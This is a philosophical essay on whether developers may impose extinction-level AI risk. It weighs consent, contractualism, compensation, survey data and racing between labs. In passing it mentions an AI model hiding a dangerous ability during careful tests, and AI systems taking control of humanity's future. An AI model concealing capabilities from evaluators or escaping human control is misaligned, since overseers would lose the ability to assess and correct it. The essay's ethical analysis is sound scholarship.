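Even a legitimate refusal might not be final. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that others may override a refusal of solar geoengineering if it comes from the main contributors to the emissions behind the problem. This seems reasonable for a country that has caused much of the warming, but it doesn't help AI developers much, because the people who might refuse AI aren't responsible for ageing or most diseases. The argument would apply best to governments that threaten the world with nuclear weapons, but overriding their refusal wouldn't settle anyone else's complaints.

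### Nobody agreed to the background risk

A defender of AI can reply that holding back on AI doesn't have everyone's consent either, since nobody consented to ageing, nuclear weapons or the next pandemic. If it's wrong to expose people to a danger without their agreement, it may seem just as wrong to leave them in one.

A surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate on him, but not to refrain from operating. The patient usually can't insist on an operation that she doesn't want to perform. She may have a duty to treat him if he asks, but that is a duty to help him, not a duty to get his consent. If the same is true of AI, developers need consent for the risk they would impose but not for dangers they fail to remove.

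This reply relies on the distinction between doing and allowing. Someone who thinks that causing a death is no worse than failing to prevent one has little reason to require permission only for causing it. So an opponent of AI can't avoid the debate about doing and allowing by appealing to consent. The appeal does explain who can lift the constraint against causing harm, and why good intentions and favorable odds don't lift it.

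Some of the background risk is man-made. Governments that built nuclear weapons, for example, imposed a risk on billions of people without asking them. An opponent of AI can say that this was also wrong and doesn't entitle a company to impose another risk. If one neighbor stores explosives in his cellar, that doesn't give another neighbor permission to do the same.

A veto depends on the distinction between doing and allowing in a way that a simple majority vote does not, because a veto always favors whatever happens if nobody acts. If every person could veto AI and could also veto a ban on it, companies and governments would both be blocked, and the result would depend on which of them had to ask first. A majority vote treats building and not building equally. A consequentialist could support such a vote because voters know what they want and companies are likely to overrate their own products.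 But she would have no reason in principle to demand a larger majority for building than for holding back.

### Children and people not yet born

More than two billion of the people whom AI might endanger are children, who can't give valid consent. Their parents can consent to medical treatment on their behalf, but mainly when it is for the child's own good. A mother may agree to a risky heart operation for her son, but not to a comparably risky experiment on him that would only help other patients. So parents could accept AI on their children's behalf only if they reasonably believed that it was better for the children.

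Children may have more to lose than the adults who would decide. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life. A woman with five years left would then have 25, so the launch would raise her life expectancy at any risk of death below 80%. Her grandson, with 70 years left, would gain only if the risk was below about 22%. At a risk of 50%, the launch would raise her life expectancy but greatly reduce his, and only she can vote. She may well vote with him in mind, as Bostrom acknowledges in a note about old people with beloved grandchildren, but it would be risky to rely on this.

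People who don't exist yet can't consent to anything. Wong treats this as a serious problem for explicit consent to geoengineering, since its effects would last for generations. But a rule that required future people's consent would also forbid building cities, burning coal, and even permanently banning AI, because these affect future people too. No policy can meet that standard, so somebody has to represent future people.

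If AI killed everyone, there would be no later generations to object that they had not consented. Future people's lack of consent is a stronger objection to outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future, because billions of people might then live under an arrangement they had no part in choosing and could not change.

Today's voters might not represent future people well. In a debate under Bostrom's paper, one reader argued that most people care far more about their living relatives than about humanity's distant future. The reader cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, which found that when asked in the most straightforward way, "participants do not find human extinction uniquely bad". Another reader replied that people's concern for humanity's future is strong even if it isn't coherent, and that almost any politician would be horrified to learn that everyone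 had become infertile. Both may be right, since people can care about the future without letting it greatly influence how they vote.

### What people say they would accept

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the signatories include five Nobel laureates and the former US national security officials Mike Mullen and Susan Rice. By July 2026 the statement had more than 71,000 signatures.

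The signatories don't specify which public must agree or how large a majority would be enough. They ask for both public support and a scientific consensus on safety, so the statement leaves open whether the public could authorize a launch that scientists still thought had, say, an 8% chance of ending in catastrophe.

The institute also published the Bryson Gillette survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Respondents read that superhuman AI would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. Of those surveyed, 64% weren't willing to accept its development under current conditions, including 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it. Only 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

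In the same survey, Bryson Gillette found that 58% of respondents thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Since 58% and 64% add up to 122%, at least 22% must have accepted Bostrom's main reason for launching and still opposed development under current conditions.

Other surveys found similar caution, but the results depend on the wording. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of 1,509 US adults wanted to pause work on AI that would beat people at most tasks, at least until tougher rules existed. Another 16% opposed a pause, and 17% weren't sure. The question attributed the proposal to "some experts" and didn't mention the possible downsides of a delay, which probably increased support.

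The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much support for a ban depends on the alternative. In June 2026 the institute asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Citing support for a ban without naming the alternative would therefore be misleading. In a separate question, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. The 82% figure may be somewhat too high, because the sample came from opt-in online panels and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters give them.

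Surveys by groups that don't campaign on AI show the same broad pattern. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February 2026, while 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were unsure. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report a late September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from a panel designed to represent the US population. It found that 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarizes its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

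It is less clear that these opinions are informed, as Häggström wants them to be. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 79% of people who knew most about current AI abilities thought possible extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least. Yet 52% of respondents who worked in AI supported unrestricted development of advanced AI. Better information might therefore change opinion in either direction, depending on where people got it.

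None of these questions asked people to accept a particular chance of extinction in exchange for a particular benefit, whereas a surgeon seeking consent would describe both the risks and the benefits. Telling a pollster that companies should develop superhuman AI isn't the same as accepting an 8% risk of dying from it. Even if we count the 16% of respondents who were supporters in the Bryson Gillette survey as having consented, and assume that the rest of the world agrees with Americans, the limit on k in the running example rises only from 1.25 to about 1.3.

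## Whether a gamble in everyone's interest needs consent

Most people haven't agreed to the risk from AI, but a defender can reply that nobody needs to ask them if the gamble is a good one for each of them. In the running example, building AI lowers the total risk of catastrophe this century from 12% to 10%. If each person's own risk falls in the same way, nobody can complain beforehand that the developers are sacrificing her for others. This is probably the best defense of AI available to someone who rejects consequentialism, because it doesn't set one person's losses against another's gains. It has three premises:

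1. Building AI lowers the risk for each person.
2. An act that improves each person's prospects is permissible.
3. The developer may rely on its own estimates of the risks.

The argument replaces actual consent with hypothetical consent, which is what people would agree to if they were well informed and thinking clearly.

### Complaints before and after the outcome

The defense fits well with contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no affected person could reasonably reject. In T. M. Scanlon's version, people may object only on their own behalf, and an objection fails if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing a man named Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob's objection is stronger than any one of theirs, and contractualists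 don't add the weaker objections together, so killing him would be wrong.

Contractualists disagree about how to apply this test when nobody knows whom an act will harm. On the ex ante version, the strength of a person's complaint depends on her prospects before the outcome is known, so a one-in-a-thousand risk of death gives her a thousandth of the complaint that certain death would. On the ex post version, if we can foresee that somebody will die, that person's complaint counts in full, even though we can't yet say who it is.

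*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates the difference with Johann Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. Another gives each child a separate 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of getting no protection and dying. About a thousand children will die if we choose the second vaccine, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralyzed leg, so an ex post contractualist must choose the first.

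Frick prefers the second, riskier vaccine. If full health is worth 10 to a child named Ann and life with a paralyzed leg is worth 8, this vaccine is worth 9.99 to her. We would choose it if she were our only patient, and the same reasoning applies to each of the other children. If Ann died, we could honestly say we had done what was best for her. Scanlon originally held the ex post view but changed his position and credited Frick's work.

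Frick also considers a vaccine that would fail for a thousand children whom doctors can already identify. He would reject this one because it offers those children nothing. His argument therefore supports AI only if no identifiable group loses from the gamble. It also has little bearing on causing harm, because the virus kills the unlucky children and the vaccine merely fails to save them.

### Pushing someone whose identity nobody knows

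The opaque footbridge case applies Frick's reasoning to an act that kills. A trolley is heading for two people, and a third is on a footbridge above the track. You can stop the trolley only by pushing the third person off. All three are inside suitcases, and each is equally likely to be the one on the bridge. Pushing lowers each person's chance of dying from two in three to one in three.

Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, argues that you should do what is best for everybody in expectation. He starts from the idea that you may act in one person's expected interests, and that many such acts can together make up an act that affects a group. The blog post *the best argument against deontology is about suitcases* retells one of his cases. A is in one of three positions, either on a trolley track or on a footbridge over it. A second track beside it has its own trolley and footbridge,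 with suitcases of sand in the same three positions. A button swaps A with the sand in the matching position and then topples whatever is on the second footbridge. If A was on the bridge, he falls and dies, but if he was on the track, the falling sand saves him. Pressing the button halves his risk and affects nobody else, so it seems you should press it.

There are similar buttons for B and C. If you press all three, everyone ends up on the second track, and whoever was on the bridge has fallen and saved the other two. Pushing the suitcase would have had the same result. Someone who refuses to push must either object to a button that only improves one person's chances or accept that three permissible steps can add up to a forbidden act.

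MacAskill and Mogensen consider the appeal to everyone's prospects as a way to escape their argument that deontologists should do almost nothing. They reply that deontologists should not accept the appeal, and they use a case of Kamm's. A town considers buying an ambulance whose onboard AI will make it impossible to stop for a pedestrian whenever running him over would save a greater number of patients inside. Everyone in the town is equally likely to walk on the roads and to need the ambulance, so buying it improves each person's prospects. MacAskill and Mogensen think the town still may not use the ambulance, for the same reason that you may not drive over a man to reach five drowning people.

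One could object that the town is using the machine to do what a human driver may not. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that the ambulance seems just as wrong if the town wants it for some other reason, such as faster journeys, or if every vehicle drives itself by law. I find their judgment plausible, but it's less clear that it extends to AI developers. The makers of Kamm's ambulance deliberately built it to run people over in certain situations. An ordinary ambulance that speeds through red lights also endangers pedestrians, but most people accept that risk because they might need the ambulance themselves. A developer that tries to make its AI safe is more like the operator of an ordinary ambulance, although an AI that nobody could stop would share the most disturbing feature of Kamm's ambulance.

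Another difference is that nobody can ask the people in the suitcases what they want, so our best guide is what they would agree to. If B could shout that he would rather take his chances with the trolley, pushing would still be in his interest, but you might kill a man who had just told you not to push. Hypothetical consent can stand in for an answer that a person can't give, but it has much less force against a refusal. Frick's patients are children, so somebody else has to decide for them, but most of the people at risk from AI are adults who can answer for themselves.

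### When ignorance makes an act permissible

If improving everyone's prospects makes an act permissible, then what we may do depends on what we know. In Rüger's version of Frick's third vaccine case, doctors have tested the children and know that the vaccine will fail for exactly a thousand of them, but a computer failure has erased the names. Every child has a 99.9% chance of full health, so ex ante contractualism permits using the vaccine, but it would not if the names were restored. Rüger can't see why losing a file should matter, since the same thousand children will die either way.

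Rüger adds a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at one box of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure the hostages. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 10, disfigured hostages are left at 9.5. If you can see that one hostage, Zeta, is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected score of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so an ex ante contractualist lets one hostage die to spare 25 others a much smaller harm. Rüger concludes that ex ante contractualism again allows small harms to be added up, which contractualists set out to avoid.

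It also gives people a reason not to find things out. The suitcase post describes a case where you are about to see who is on the bridge, after which you may no longer push. You would have a strong reason to blind yourself first. Similarly, an AI company could avoid studying whether its product would harm some groups more than others, and keep claiming the gamble is good for everyone.

Frick has a partial answer. He thinks we may give children a vaccine without identifying those it will fail, as long as the test would cost more than people can justifiably expect us to spend. The same standard would require an AI company to carry out any affordable test, and a company that can spend billions of dollars on training could afford many.

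Kowalczyk (2023), in *People in Suitcases*, argues that combining constraints with the pursuit of everyone's interests causes trouble when you have several decisions to make over time. In one of his cases, you can push the suitcase at noon or wait until one o'clock, by which time everyone will have looked out. Pushing at noon is worse for the survivors, who have to listen to an hour of screaming. But you know that at one o'clock you will see whom you would kill and so no longer be permitted to push. If you plan around this, you should push at noon, although pushing later would be better for everybody.

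You could avoid this by making a plan at noon and sticking to it. But then you might be allowed to kill an identified person today because, years ago, everyone would have welcomed a plan to do so. Sticking to a plan would also be reckless for AI. If a company began a project when it seemed good for everyone and then found that the system was more dangerous than expected, the original prospects would no longer justify a launch.

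Another problem is that people's prospects can depend on how we describe them, as *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues. A, B and C each gain if you push the suitcase. But we can also describe the same three people as "the person on the bridge" and "the two people on the track", and the person on the bridge goes from certain survival to certain death. This problem matters less for extinction, because an AI that kills everyone kills each person however we describe them. It matters more for the benefits, since "people who would live to 100 without AI" have less to gain than "people who would die young".

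The opposite position is also uncomfortable, because someone who refuses to push the opaque suitcase still has to explain what is wrong with Hare's buttons. The suitcase post concludes that deontologists have no way out. But if both positions have strange implications, that is also a reason not to base the case for an 8% risk of extinction on either of them.

### The objection that someone will certainly die

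An ex post contractualist can reply to Hare that somebody is on the footbridge, that pushing will kill her, and that our not knowing who she is doesn't weaken her objection. But this reasoning may forbid too much, because almost any useful activity will eventually kill someone if enough people take part. Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that principles that avoid adding up harms work only in a handful of odd cases, and would "rule out all action" if extended to ordinary risky conduct.

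Endörfer defends a more moderate ex post view, on which a complaint counts in full only if it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer the harm. If it is less likely, contractualists can discount the complaint. He also allows the number of deaths to break ties. If speeding ambulances will kill one person and slow ones will let two patients die, the strongest complaint on each side is a death, so the second patient's death decides in favor of speeding. Some contractualists reject this tie-breaker.

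On Endörfer's view, the ex post objection doesn't apply to the all-or-nothing danger from AI. If AI had an independent 8% chance of killing each person, about 640 million people would almost certainly die, and each of them would have a full-strength complaint. But if there is a single 8% chance that AI kills everyone, it will probably kill nobody, so contractualists may discount everyone's complaint. It seems wrong that a danger should be easier to justify when it threatens everyone at once, especially since humanity would survive the loss of 640 million people but not the loss of everyone.

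An opponent could answer that AI will almost certainly kill someone, perhaps through an accident or a criminal's misuse, even if it never causes a catastrophe. But without AI, people it would have saved will certainly die too. If we break the tie by numbers, we should make whichever choice leads to fewer deaths, no matter who causes them. An opponent who uses ex post contractualism to argue against a safer future must therefore add the doctrine of doing and allowing.

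### Compensation when nobody survives

Endörfer mainly asks what we owe people when a permissible risk turns out badly. He describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when a piece of an airplane falls on him. Ten million people live under the flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so about ten will be hurt. If $500,000 would make up for the loss, an airline could pay that sum to anyone it injures, or pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and owe them nothing more.

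Both schemes are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand, so an ex ante contractualist who assumes that people care only about expected value can't explain why Jeb should get the larger payment. If the airline offered a dollar in advance instead, the contractualist would have to prefer that offer. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell a man who has lost an arm that he is owed nothing beyond the dollar. Ex post contractualists avoid this because they judge the scheme from the position of the person who gets hurt, and they can permit flying as long as the airline fully compensates that person.

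Ex ante contractualists might reply that we have a separate duty to help Jeb. Endörfer answers that if this help were as generous as full compensation, ex post contractualists could permit flying too, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage. Covering only a trip to the hospital would still be callous. Ex ante contractualists might also say that most people dislike risk and would want the insurance. But a large enough advance payment, perhaps $10,000, would persuade most people to give up the insurance, and Jeb would still have lost his arm.

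An AI developer could compensate people afterwards only if the harm were limited. Full compensation leaves a person no worse off than she would have been without the harm, and Endörfer accepts that nothing can do this for someone who has died. Extinction would also leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. If AI instead took control of humanity's future without killing everyone, the survivors would have a very strong claim to compensation, but the developer would probably no longer be able to provide it.

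The remaining option is to compensate people in advance. If each life is valued at a modest $1 million, an 8% risk of death calls for $80,000 per person, or $640 trillion for everyone, which is several times what the world produces in a year. No company could pay this in cash. A defender could answer that AI itself is the compensation, because it offers protection from other dangers and a longer life. That seems right in principle, but each person would have to receive enough of those benefits to make up for the risk, unlike Jeb, who got the falling debris and none of the flights.

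Fully compensating people for a risk doesn't always justify imposing it. Endörfer imagines someone who loads five bullets into a six-chambered gun, fires it at a stranger's legs and pays for any injury. Both kinds of contractualist can condemn this, because people may reject principles for reasons other than their results, such as a threat to their autonomy. He quotes Peter Railton's warning against treating compensation as "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others". Contractualism doesn't always require individual consent, since people who live under flight paths don't each get a veto. But exposing people to an 8% risk of death without giving them any say is a much more serious affront than flying planes over their homes, and it remains an affront even if the gamble improves their prospects.

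### Whom extinction would wrong

If contractualists may count only the objections people have on their own behalf, it isn't obvious that extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two.

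People who will never exist can't object to being left out, so on her view an AI company that ended humanity would wrong the people it killed or traumatized, but not the generations who would have followed them. A company that failed to prevent extinction wouldn't wrong those generations either. It could only have wronged living people it could have saved, and whether it did would depend on how much it had to give up to save them.

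This makes the defense of AI simpler, since developers would have to justify themselves only to people who exist. But a defender can no longer count the protection of future generations as a benefit if nobody in those generations could have complained about its absence. The 12% and 10% then matter only through their effects on people now alive.

Frick disagrees about why extinction is wrong. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) reports that he also rejects complaints from people who never exist, but thinks extinction is wrong for reasons other than its effects on individuals. If he is right, a developer could improve everyone's prospects and still face a moral objection. However, a reason to preserve humanity would count against extinction from any cause, so on its own it would favor whichever choice made extinction less likely.

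### Who gains from the gamble

A fall in humanity's risk over a century isn't the same as a fall in each person's risk, because few people now alive will live through the whole century. Suppose the 12% danger without AI is spread evenly over a hundred years. If developers launch AI today, the 8% danger from AI comes at once, and the remaining 2% is spread evenly over the century. Launching AI then reduces the other danger by 0.1 percentage points a year, so it takes 80 years to offset the 8 points it adds. Bostrom gives global life expectancy at birth as roughly 73 years. Unless AI also lengthens people's lives, even the average newborn is more likely to die in a catastrophe if developers launch.

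| Years of life left without AI | Risk of dying in a catastrophe in that time, without AI | The same risk with AI | Highest AI risk at which life expectancy rises, if a launch adds 10 years | If it adds 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6% | 8.1% | 67% | 50% |
| 40 | 4.8% | 8.8% | 20% | 11% |
| 70 | 8.4% | 9.4% | 12.5% | 7% |

So the claim that the risk falls for each person is false for nearly everyone alive, even on figures chosen to favor AI. It would be closer to the truth if the AI danger were also spread over many decades. Otherwise, the defender has to argue that AI would lengthen lives. The last two columns of the table assume this, and leave out the other catastrophes to keep the arithmetic simple. If a successful launch adds ten years to everyone's life, launching with an 8% risk raises life expectancy for all three people. If it adds only five, launching lowers life expectancy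 for the person with 70 years left, like the grandson in the earlier example, though it is still good for his grandmother, who had five years left.

Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ in this way. He expects an earlier launch to suit people who are old, sick, poor or miserable, since they have less to lose and more to gain. He also notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others. Someone who could never afford the new treatments would be in Jeb's position, facing the danger from AI without the longer life that was supposed to make up for it.

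People also value long life differently. Bostrom allows for this with a curve on which each extra year adds less value than the one before. With the steepness he takes from health economics, someone with 40 years left would accept a risk of death of up to about 26% to gain 20 more, or 33% if she valued every year equally. A far more cautious person, who would accept at most a 10% risk to double her remaining life, would accept only about 6% for the extra 20 years on the same type of curve. Taking an 8% risk to gain those years would be good for the first person and bad for the second, though both have the same life expectancy.

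At the extreme, some people think that a life of about 70 years is complete and that living much longer adds little. Bostrom argues against this view, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it also suggests that many would be reluctant to risk their remaining time for a better life later. So we can't assume from their age alone that they would welcome the gamble.

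### Whether a safer launch would be better for everyone

A gamble on AI isn't justified merely by being better than a world without AI if people could have had a better gamble. Endörfer quotes Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk when a lower one would bring a similar benefit. If developers could halve the AI risk by spending more on safety without delaying the launch, everyone would be better off except perhaps the investors, whose lower profits would be a much smaller burden than a four-percentage-point increase in someone's chance of being killed.

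A delay is harder to judge because it would also harm some people. Suppose that waiting five years would cut the AI risk from 8% to 4%, that a launch would add ten years to people's lives, and that death rates stay constant until the launch, as in Bostrom's model. Waiting would raise the life expectancy of a grandson with 70 years left by nearly three years. It would lower that of his grandmother, who has five years left, by about five years, mostly because she would probably die before the launch. The grandson could reject an immediate launch under Cai's principle, but his grandmother could answer that the later benefit isn't similar at all for her.

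If we follow contractualism and compare only the strongest individual complaints, the grandmother's is larger than the grandson's, so developers should launch now. This holds even if there are a thousand grandsons for every grandmother, because contractualists don't add complaints together. The odd result is that a few people close to death could commit billions of others to a more dangerous launch. Someone who thinks that causing harm is worse than failing to help can resist this by giving more weight to the grandson's complaint, since developers would endanger him by launching but only fail to save her by waiting. But then an improvement in people's overall prospects no longer settles whether developers may launch.

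### Relying on the developer's estimates

People agree about the probabilities in the vaccine and footbridge cases, but not in the case of AI. The 2023 survey of AI researchers found a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. If we replace the 8% in the running example with the median and change nothing else, the total risk with AI is 7%, compared with 12% without it, so the launch improves people's prospects. If we use the mean, the total risk with AI is 18.2%, so the launch worsens them.

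A developer can't be expected to satisfy everybody's beliefs. If someone refuses a vaccine because she thinks it contains a tracking device, her refusal doesn't show that the vaccine is against her interest. But many of the people who give high estimates of AI risk are experts whose reasons other experts take seriously. When informed people disagree this much, telling someone that the developer has calculated that the gamble is in her interest isn't much of a justification.

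The developer also has little room for error. In the running example, the gamble has no benefit if the true AI risk is 10% rather than the estimated 8%, which is an underestimate of only a fifth. Any larger underestimate makes it a bad gamble. Nobody can currently measure the danger of a system that doesn't exist yet with nearly that much precision.

Profit makes such a mistake more likely. Bostrom notes that the people behind a successful launch might gain disproportionate "profits and glory". They would gain these on top of the longer life that everyone is supposed to get, so a launch could be worth the risk to a company's owners and still be a bad bet for everyone else. Surgeons may charge for operations, but a patient who learns that her surgeon will earn a fortune from a dangerous procedure, and nothing from a safer one, should want a second opinion from someone who won't be paid for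 either.

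## What developers answer for when rivals are racing

AI developers often say that if they held back, a rival would build the same thing. Whether this is a good defence depends on the accusation. Saying that a developer is responsible for a danger might mean that it acted wrongly, deserves blame, owes the victims compensation, or has a special duty to reduce the danger. A developer that is responsible in one of these senses is usually, but not always, responsible in the others.

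A nurse who injects the wrong drug because a supplier mislabelled the bottle has done the wrong thing, but nobody should blame her. An AI company could be in her position if its model hid a dangerous ability during careful tests. Conversely, a man who gives his uncle what he believes is poison deserves blame even if the bottle contains the medicine his uncle needs. So does a company that releases a model it believes to be unsafe, even if the model turns out to be harmless. (Philosophers who judge acts by the agent's evidence would say that the man acted wrongly and the nurse didn't.)

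People can also owe compensation without having done anything wrong. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He is justified in doing this, but he should pay the owner afterwards. The Minnesota Supreme Court ruled similarly in 1910, in a case where a captain had kept his ship tied to somebody else's dock during a storm. It agreed that he had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage. So even if building AI is the right choice, developers may owe compensation to the people it hurts.

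Someone can have a special duty without having wronged anyone. A camper who lights a fire in a permitted place has to watch it, even though other campers don't. Likewise, a company that tested its model properly and later discovers a flaw has to deal with it.

If a rival would have built AI anyway, that might make building it permissible, or at least easier to forgive. It does much less to cancel the developer's other two kinds of responsibility, which are to pay for harm and to keep watch over what it built. The shipowner would still have had to pay if another ship had been waiting for the berth, and you still have to watch your own campfire when other people have lit theirs.

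### Counting only what one company adds

A single company can't stop everyone else from building AI, so it may want to treat its rivals' AI as part of the background risk and answer only for its marginal risk, the difference between total risk with and without its participation.

A critic argued in 2026 that this standard makes reckless behavior look reasonable. The critic imagined a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. If the staff learned that another laboratory was equally careless, their own carelessness would be no more acceptable. The standard also does little to limit total risk. Ten companies that each add one percentage point of risk a month together add ten, and a company whose next step looks too dangerous can move just as fast by taking smaller steps.

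The critic also thought that the marginal risk would usually be unacceptable anyway. There are only three to ten leading developers, so each one's share should be between a third and a tenth of the total. A commenter replied that the share could be far smaller. In the commenter's example, each developer has an 80% chance of building superintelligence and, if it does, a 10% chance of making it safe. The first developer to build it determines what happens to everyone, because a safe superintelligence would stop dangerous ones from appearing later.

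| Number of developers | Chance that somebody builds superintelligence | Chance of catastrophe | Percentage points added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 |

The critic accepted the correction, but it seems to make the standard look worse. With three developers, each has about a 30% chance of being the one that ends the world, for a total risk of about 90%, and each can truthfully say that it adds only 2.9 percentage points to that total. Those three contributions add up to less than nine points, so if companies answer only for marginal risk, nobody answers for the other 80 or so. Franz, the SS officer whose colleague would have killed the prisoner in his place, could have used the same defence.

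Another commenter objected that people in the industry think they make things better, and that hardly any of them defend building AI by saying they make things only slightly worse. The critic replied that the criticism was aimed at how AI policy had adopted marginal risk as a standard, not at particular people's reasons. That may be fair, but the claim to make things better is the more serious defence, and the same model can be used to test it.

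Suppose the third developer has a 30% chance of making superintelligence safe, while its rivals still have 10%. The chance of catastrophe is 86.4% if it stays out and about 82.7% if it joins. Joining lowers the chance of catastrophe as long as the developer's chance of success is above about 19%, so it needs to be only about twice as likely as its rivals to make superintelligence safe.

However, this developer would itself end the world in about 23 of every 100 worlds. With the caused-harm weight k, joining scores 23.1k + 59.5 and staying out scores 86.4, so the developer may join only if k is below about 1.16. One could object that in four-fifths of the worlds where it gets there first, a rival would otherwise have destroyed humanity. If we apply the extra weight only to the remaining fifth, following Kamm's idea that killing usually takes life the victim would otherwise have had, the limit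 rises to about 1.9, so anyone who thinks causing a catastrophe is twice as bad as failing to prevent one should still stay out.

The model also assumes that a new competitor doesn't change how the others behave. If pressure from the newcomer cut its rivals' chance of making superintelligence safe from 10% to 5%, the total would be 86.0%, and nearly all of the benefit of joining would disappear.

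### Working for a company that endangers people

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about the danger of AI systems seizing power. He left in November 2025 to help Anthropic decide what character its model Claude should have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says that AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing or playing an important role in such a disaster.

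He rejects Bostrom's competing-risks argument. He thinks the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the danger, probably not even for a selfish person, who would do better to wait a few years for safety research. In his view, the only viable justifications for trying to build it now appeal to the possibility that "someone else will develop it anyways". He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let Anthropic or its competitors proceed.

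Carlsmith nevertheless believes, without much confidence, that Anthropic does more good than harm. A leading company can study the most advanced models, show the public how they misbehave, set an example for the industry and support regulation, and he thinks these benefits outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race. He feels worse about AI development when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he warns that one should also imagine what its staff would be doing instead. He is wary of any argument that relies on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

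Carlsmith thinks he might be right to work at Anthropic even if the company did more harm than good. A new employee usually strengthens whatever an organization is already doing, so joining a harmful one is normally harmful. But a particular job there can still do more good than harm. He knows people doing safety work at institutions he considers much worse than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to be there. He recognizes that good consequences don't show that joining is permissible, since a deontologist could still object. To judge whether it is permissible, he relies mostly on his intuitions about the people he knows.

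Bernard Williams invented a similar case in 1973 to raise doubts about utilitarianism. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job, and if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research much more eagerly. Williams thought it too simple to say that George must obviously take the job, because that ignores the difference between what George does and what someone else does if he refuses.

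Carlsmith's position is easier to defend than George's, since George would have to work on the weapons, even if slowly, while a safety researcher can spend her time reducing the danger. The line between reducing the danger and adding to it isn't always clear, because a better-behaved model is also easier to sell. Only employees can use this defence, because Anthropic itself can't say that it is merely trying to improve a company that would exist anyway.

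A reader of Carlsmith's post objected that he could do more good by campaigning for a treaty to restrain all the AI companies. Carlsmith supports that kind of restraint but thinks people can also promote it from inside a company. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, chose to leave. Fortune (2026) reports that he resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes him speaking at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters in November. He and Carlsmith may agree about morality and disagree only about how much a company can do to change the race from within.

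### Causing harm to stop others causing more

Many deontologists hold that you may not cause harm even to stop other people from causing more of it. In an online debate about Anthropic, one participant imagined several people who all plan to murder Bob. The participant thought that you still may not murder Bob yourself, even if your method is slightly less likely to work than theirs, and that you likewise may not build a doomsday machine that is a little safer than everyone else's.

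The other participant preferred the comparison to a surgeon who tries a dangerous operation on a dying patient, which drew the obvious reply that surgeons need consent. Neither comparison is very close. No AI company wants to end the world the way a murderer wants Bob dead, and a patient has only one surgeon, while each AI company has rivals.

Suppose instead that two drunk men are fighting over who will drive a full bus down a mountain. You have been drinking too, but less. If they are certain to set off and you can't find anyone sober, it seems permissible to take the wheel, even though you may then be the one who kills the passengers. But you should try hiding the keys first. And if you had sold the tickets and started the engine, it would be hard to accept your excuse that the bus was going to leave anyway.

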